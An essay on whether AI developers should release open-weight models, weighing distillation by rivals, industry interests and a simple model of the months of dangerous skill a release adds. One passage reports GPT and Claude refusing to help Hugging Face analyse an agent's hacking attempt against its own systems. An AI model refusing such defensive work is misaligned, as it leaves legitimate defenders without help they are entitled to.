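1 − 0.5⁸ = 99.6%.

If one of the eight developers decides never to publish, the chance that any of the others will is still 99.2%. If all eight agree to be careful and each one's chance drops to 5%, the chance that at least one publishes falls to 34%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever many developers have the ability. With only two developers at 50% each, one developer's restraint would lower the chance from 75% to 50%.

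So the publishing argument supports an agreement among developers more than restraint by any one of them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can help identify where such coordination would help but can't bring it about. Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says they would have to be global, which means China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China also has an interest in preventing them.

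### American open models as a lawful alternative

Some people want the United States to respond to distillation by releasing more open models. American startups may train on Kimi's outputs but may not use GPT's or Claude's to train competing models. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how American models' abilities allegedly reach Chinese models through unauthorised distillation, then return to American companies through lawful use of those Chinese models. American companies would not need this route if they had a strong American open model or permission to learn from a closed one.

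Sequoia proposes that closed developers sell training rights to vetted Western companies. Access would lag behind the frontier, cover only certain skills, and be metered and audited. The most sensitive biological and hacking skills could be excluded. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, would take no action against Chinese distillers and suggests "an American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Hedlin makes the case on safety grounds, since most of the capable open-weight models now come from China and the United States could develop safer ones.

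Many of the people making these arguments would profit from the result. Sequoia and Y Combinator invest in startups, which would get cheaper models that they could own and modify. Nvidia organised the July industry letter in favour of open weights, which eventually had more than 250 signatories. The signatories listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Y Combinator, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, chip makers such as AMD and Intel, and cloud companies that charge for running models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, adds that Nvidia wants to avoid depending on a few large customers who could design their own chips. Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, and Brand's employer also signed the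 letter.

Developers of closed models have interests too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that they stand to benefit when governments scrutinise open models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter days after it came out, but Anthropic did not. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. These interests are a reason to rely more on test results than on company statements, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

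American open models would probably reduce Western companies' dependence on Chinese ones. The potential market is large: Sequoia cites a report that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. American open models would do much less to stop distillation campaigns. The developers accused of running these campaigns already have strong open models, including their own, and allegedly seek Claude's outputs for skills that open models lack. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was almost six months behind the closed frontier at its release. An American open model could replace Claude as a teacher only if it were about as good, in which case rivals could freely generate the kind of outputs they now have to collect through false accounts.

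The safety argument is limited in a similar way, because a safer American model does not remove less safe Chinese ones from the internet, and an attacker will choose whichever model is most useful. A safer model can still protect ordinary users, who mostly keep the safeguards a model comes with. Sequoia's licensing plan might spread dangerous skills less than an open release would, but it allows buyers to publish the models they train. Withholding only obviously dangerous subjects may not be enough either, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training.

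### Gap recovered, lag and number of actors

How much a release adds depends mainly on how well rivals' copies reproduce the dangerous skill, how late the copies appear and how many developers can make one. Let *r* be the gap recovered for that skill, *L* the lag in months and *n* the number of other developers able to make and publish a copy. If each publishes with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

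*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Over a period of *H* months, releasing the original gives the public *H* months of the full skill. If its developer withholds it, the public can expect the equivalent of *qr*(*H* − *L*) months from a copy. The release therefore adds

*H* − *qr*(*H* − *L*).

The table uses a period of 24 months and *p* = 0.5. All the other values are illustrative too.

| Case | *r* | Lag in months | Other developers | Months of full skill added |
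|---|---|---|---|---|
| General coding assistant | 0.9 | 4 | 7 | 6.1 |
| Rare dangerous ability | 0.2 | 12 | 2 | 22.2 |
| The same, with a shorter lag | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 21.0 |
| The same, with more developers | 0.2 | 12 | 7 | 21.6 |
| The same, with a better copy | 0.9 | 12 | 2 | 15.9 |

For the rare ability, a shorter lag or more developers makes hardly any difference, because each copy has only a fifth of the skill. Much better copies make more difference, but even with them the release adds almost 16 months. The substitution argument is strong only when good copies are likely to appear quickly.

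The calculation treats half the skill as half the danger, which is often wrong. An attacker who can complete nine of the ten steps of an attack may be no danger, or may need only a little help from an expert. The calculation also leaves out how much harm each month does and how much good the release would do. Kapoor and colleagues' framework also doesn't weigh risks against benefits or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model.

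*r* is hardest to establish for dangerous skills. Nearly all the controlled experiments measured mathematics, science questions and ordinary programming. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, and whether existing open-weight models already help an attacker just as much.

### A general coding assistant

Suppose a company has a coding assistant about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro and is deciding whether to release it openly. Other developers can already download Kimi and train their own models on its outputs, and several of them could build something similar. The company's release would give attackers almost nothing new, while users would gain another supplier to choose from and a model they can adapt. The case for release is strong, provided the company checks that its model has no dangerous skill that Kimi lacks.

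The case is harder if the assistant matches the best closed models. Skill at programming carries over to hacking, so a leading coding model is also a leading hacking model, even if its developer doesn't describe it as one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind at hacking, and publishing a frontier coding model would close that gap. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking gap already leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

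Defenders also use open models, and the industry letter argues that they need models as capable as the attackers'. Brand describes how, in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face tried to analyse an agent's attempt to hack its systems. GPT and Claude refused to help because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a weaker model. Amodei replies that broad access may help attackers at least as much as defenders. For software, a developer can get much of the benefit and avoid much of the risk by giving defenders the model first and publishing it a few months later, once they have fixed the flaws it finds.

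### A model with a rare biological or cyber ability

Suppose a closed model can guide someone through a biological attack that existing models can't help with. The marginal risk would come from what it can do beyond giving general laboratory advice, which would not be rare. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, and that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months overall.

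For dangerous biological abilities, distillation is a poor substitute for the weights. Filters block most of the relevant answers, so a rival would collect few examples, and it could not easily check them because no program can score a biological experiment as it can a mathematics problem. Few developers would have the expertise to fill the gaps, and some of those would decide not to publish. Releasing the weights would therefore add nearly the whole ability to what others could get through distillation, and nobody could undo the release.

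Biology is a worse risk than hacking because defences take longer to build. Amodei expects that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks. If a rival were going to publish the same ability in eight months, withholding a model with a rare hacking skill could give defenders most of the time they needed, but that would not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

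A developer should withhold both the hacking model and the biological model, but for different lengths of time. It could publish the hacking model once defenders have caught up, as Seger and colleagues suggest for models that society has learned to cope with. The biological model would have to stay closed for years, which protects people only if every other developer that reaches the same ability keeps its model closed too.
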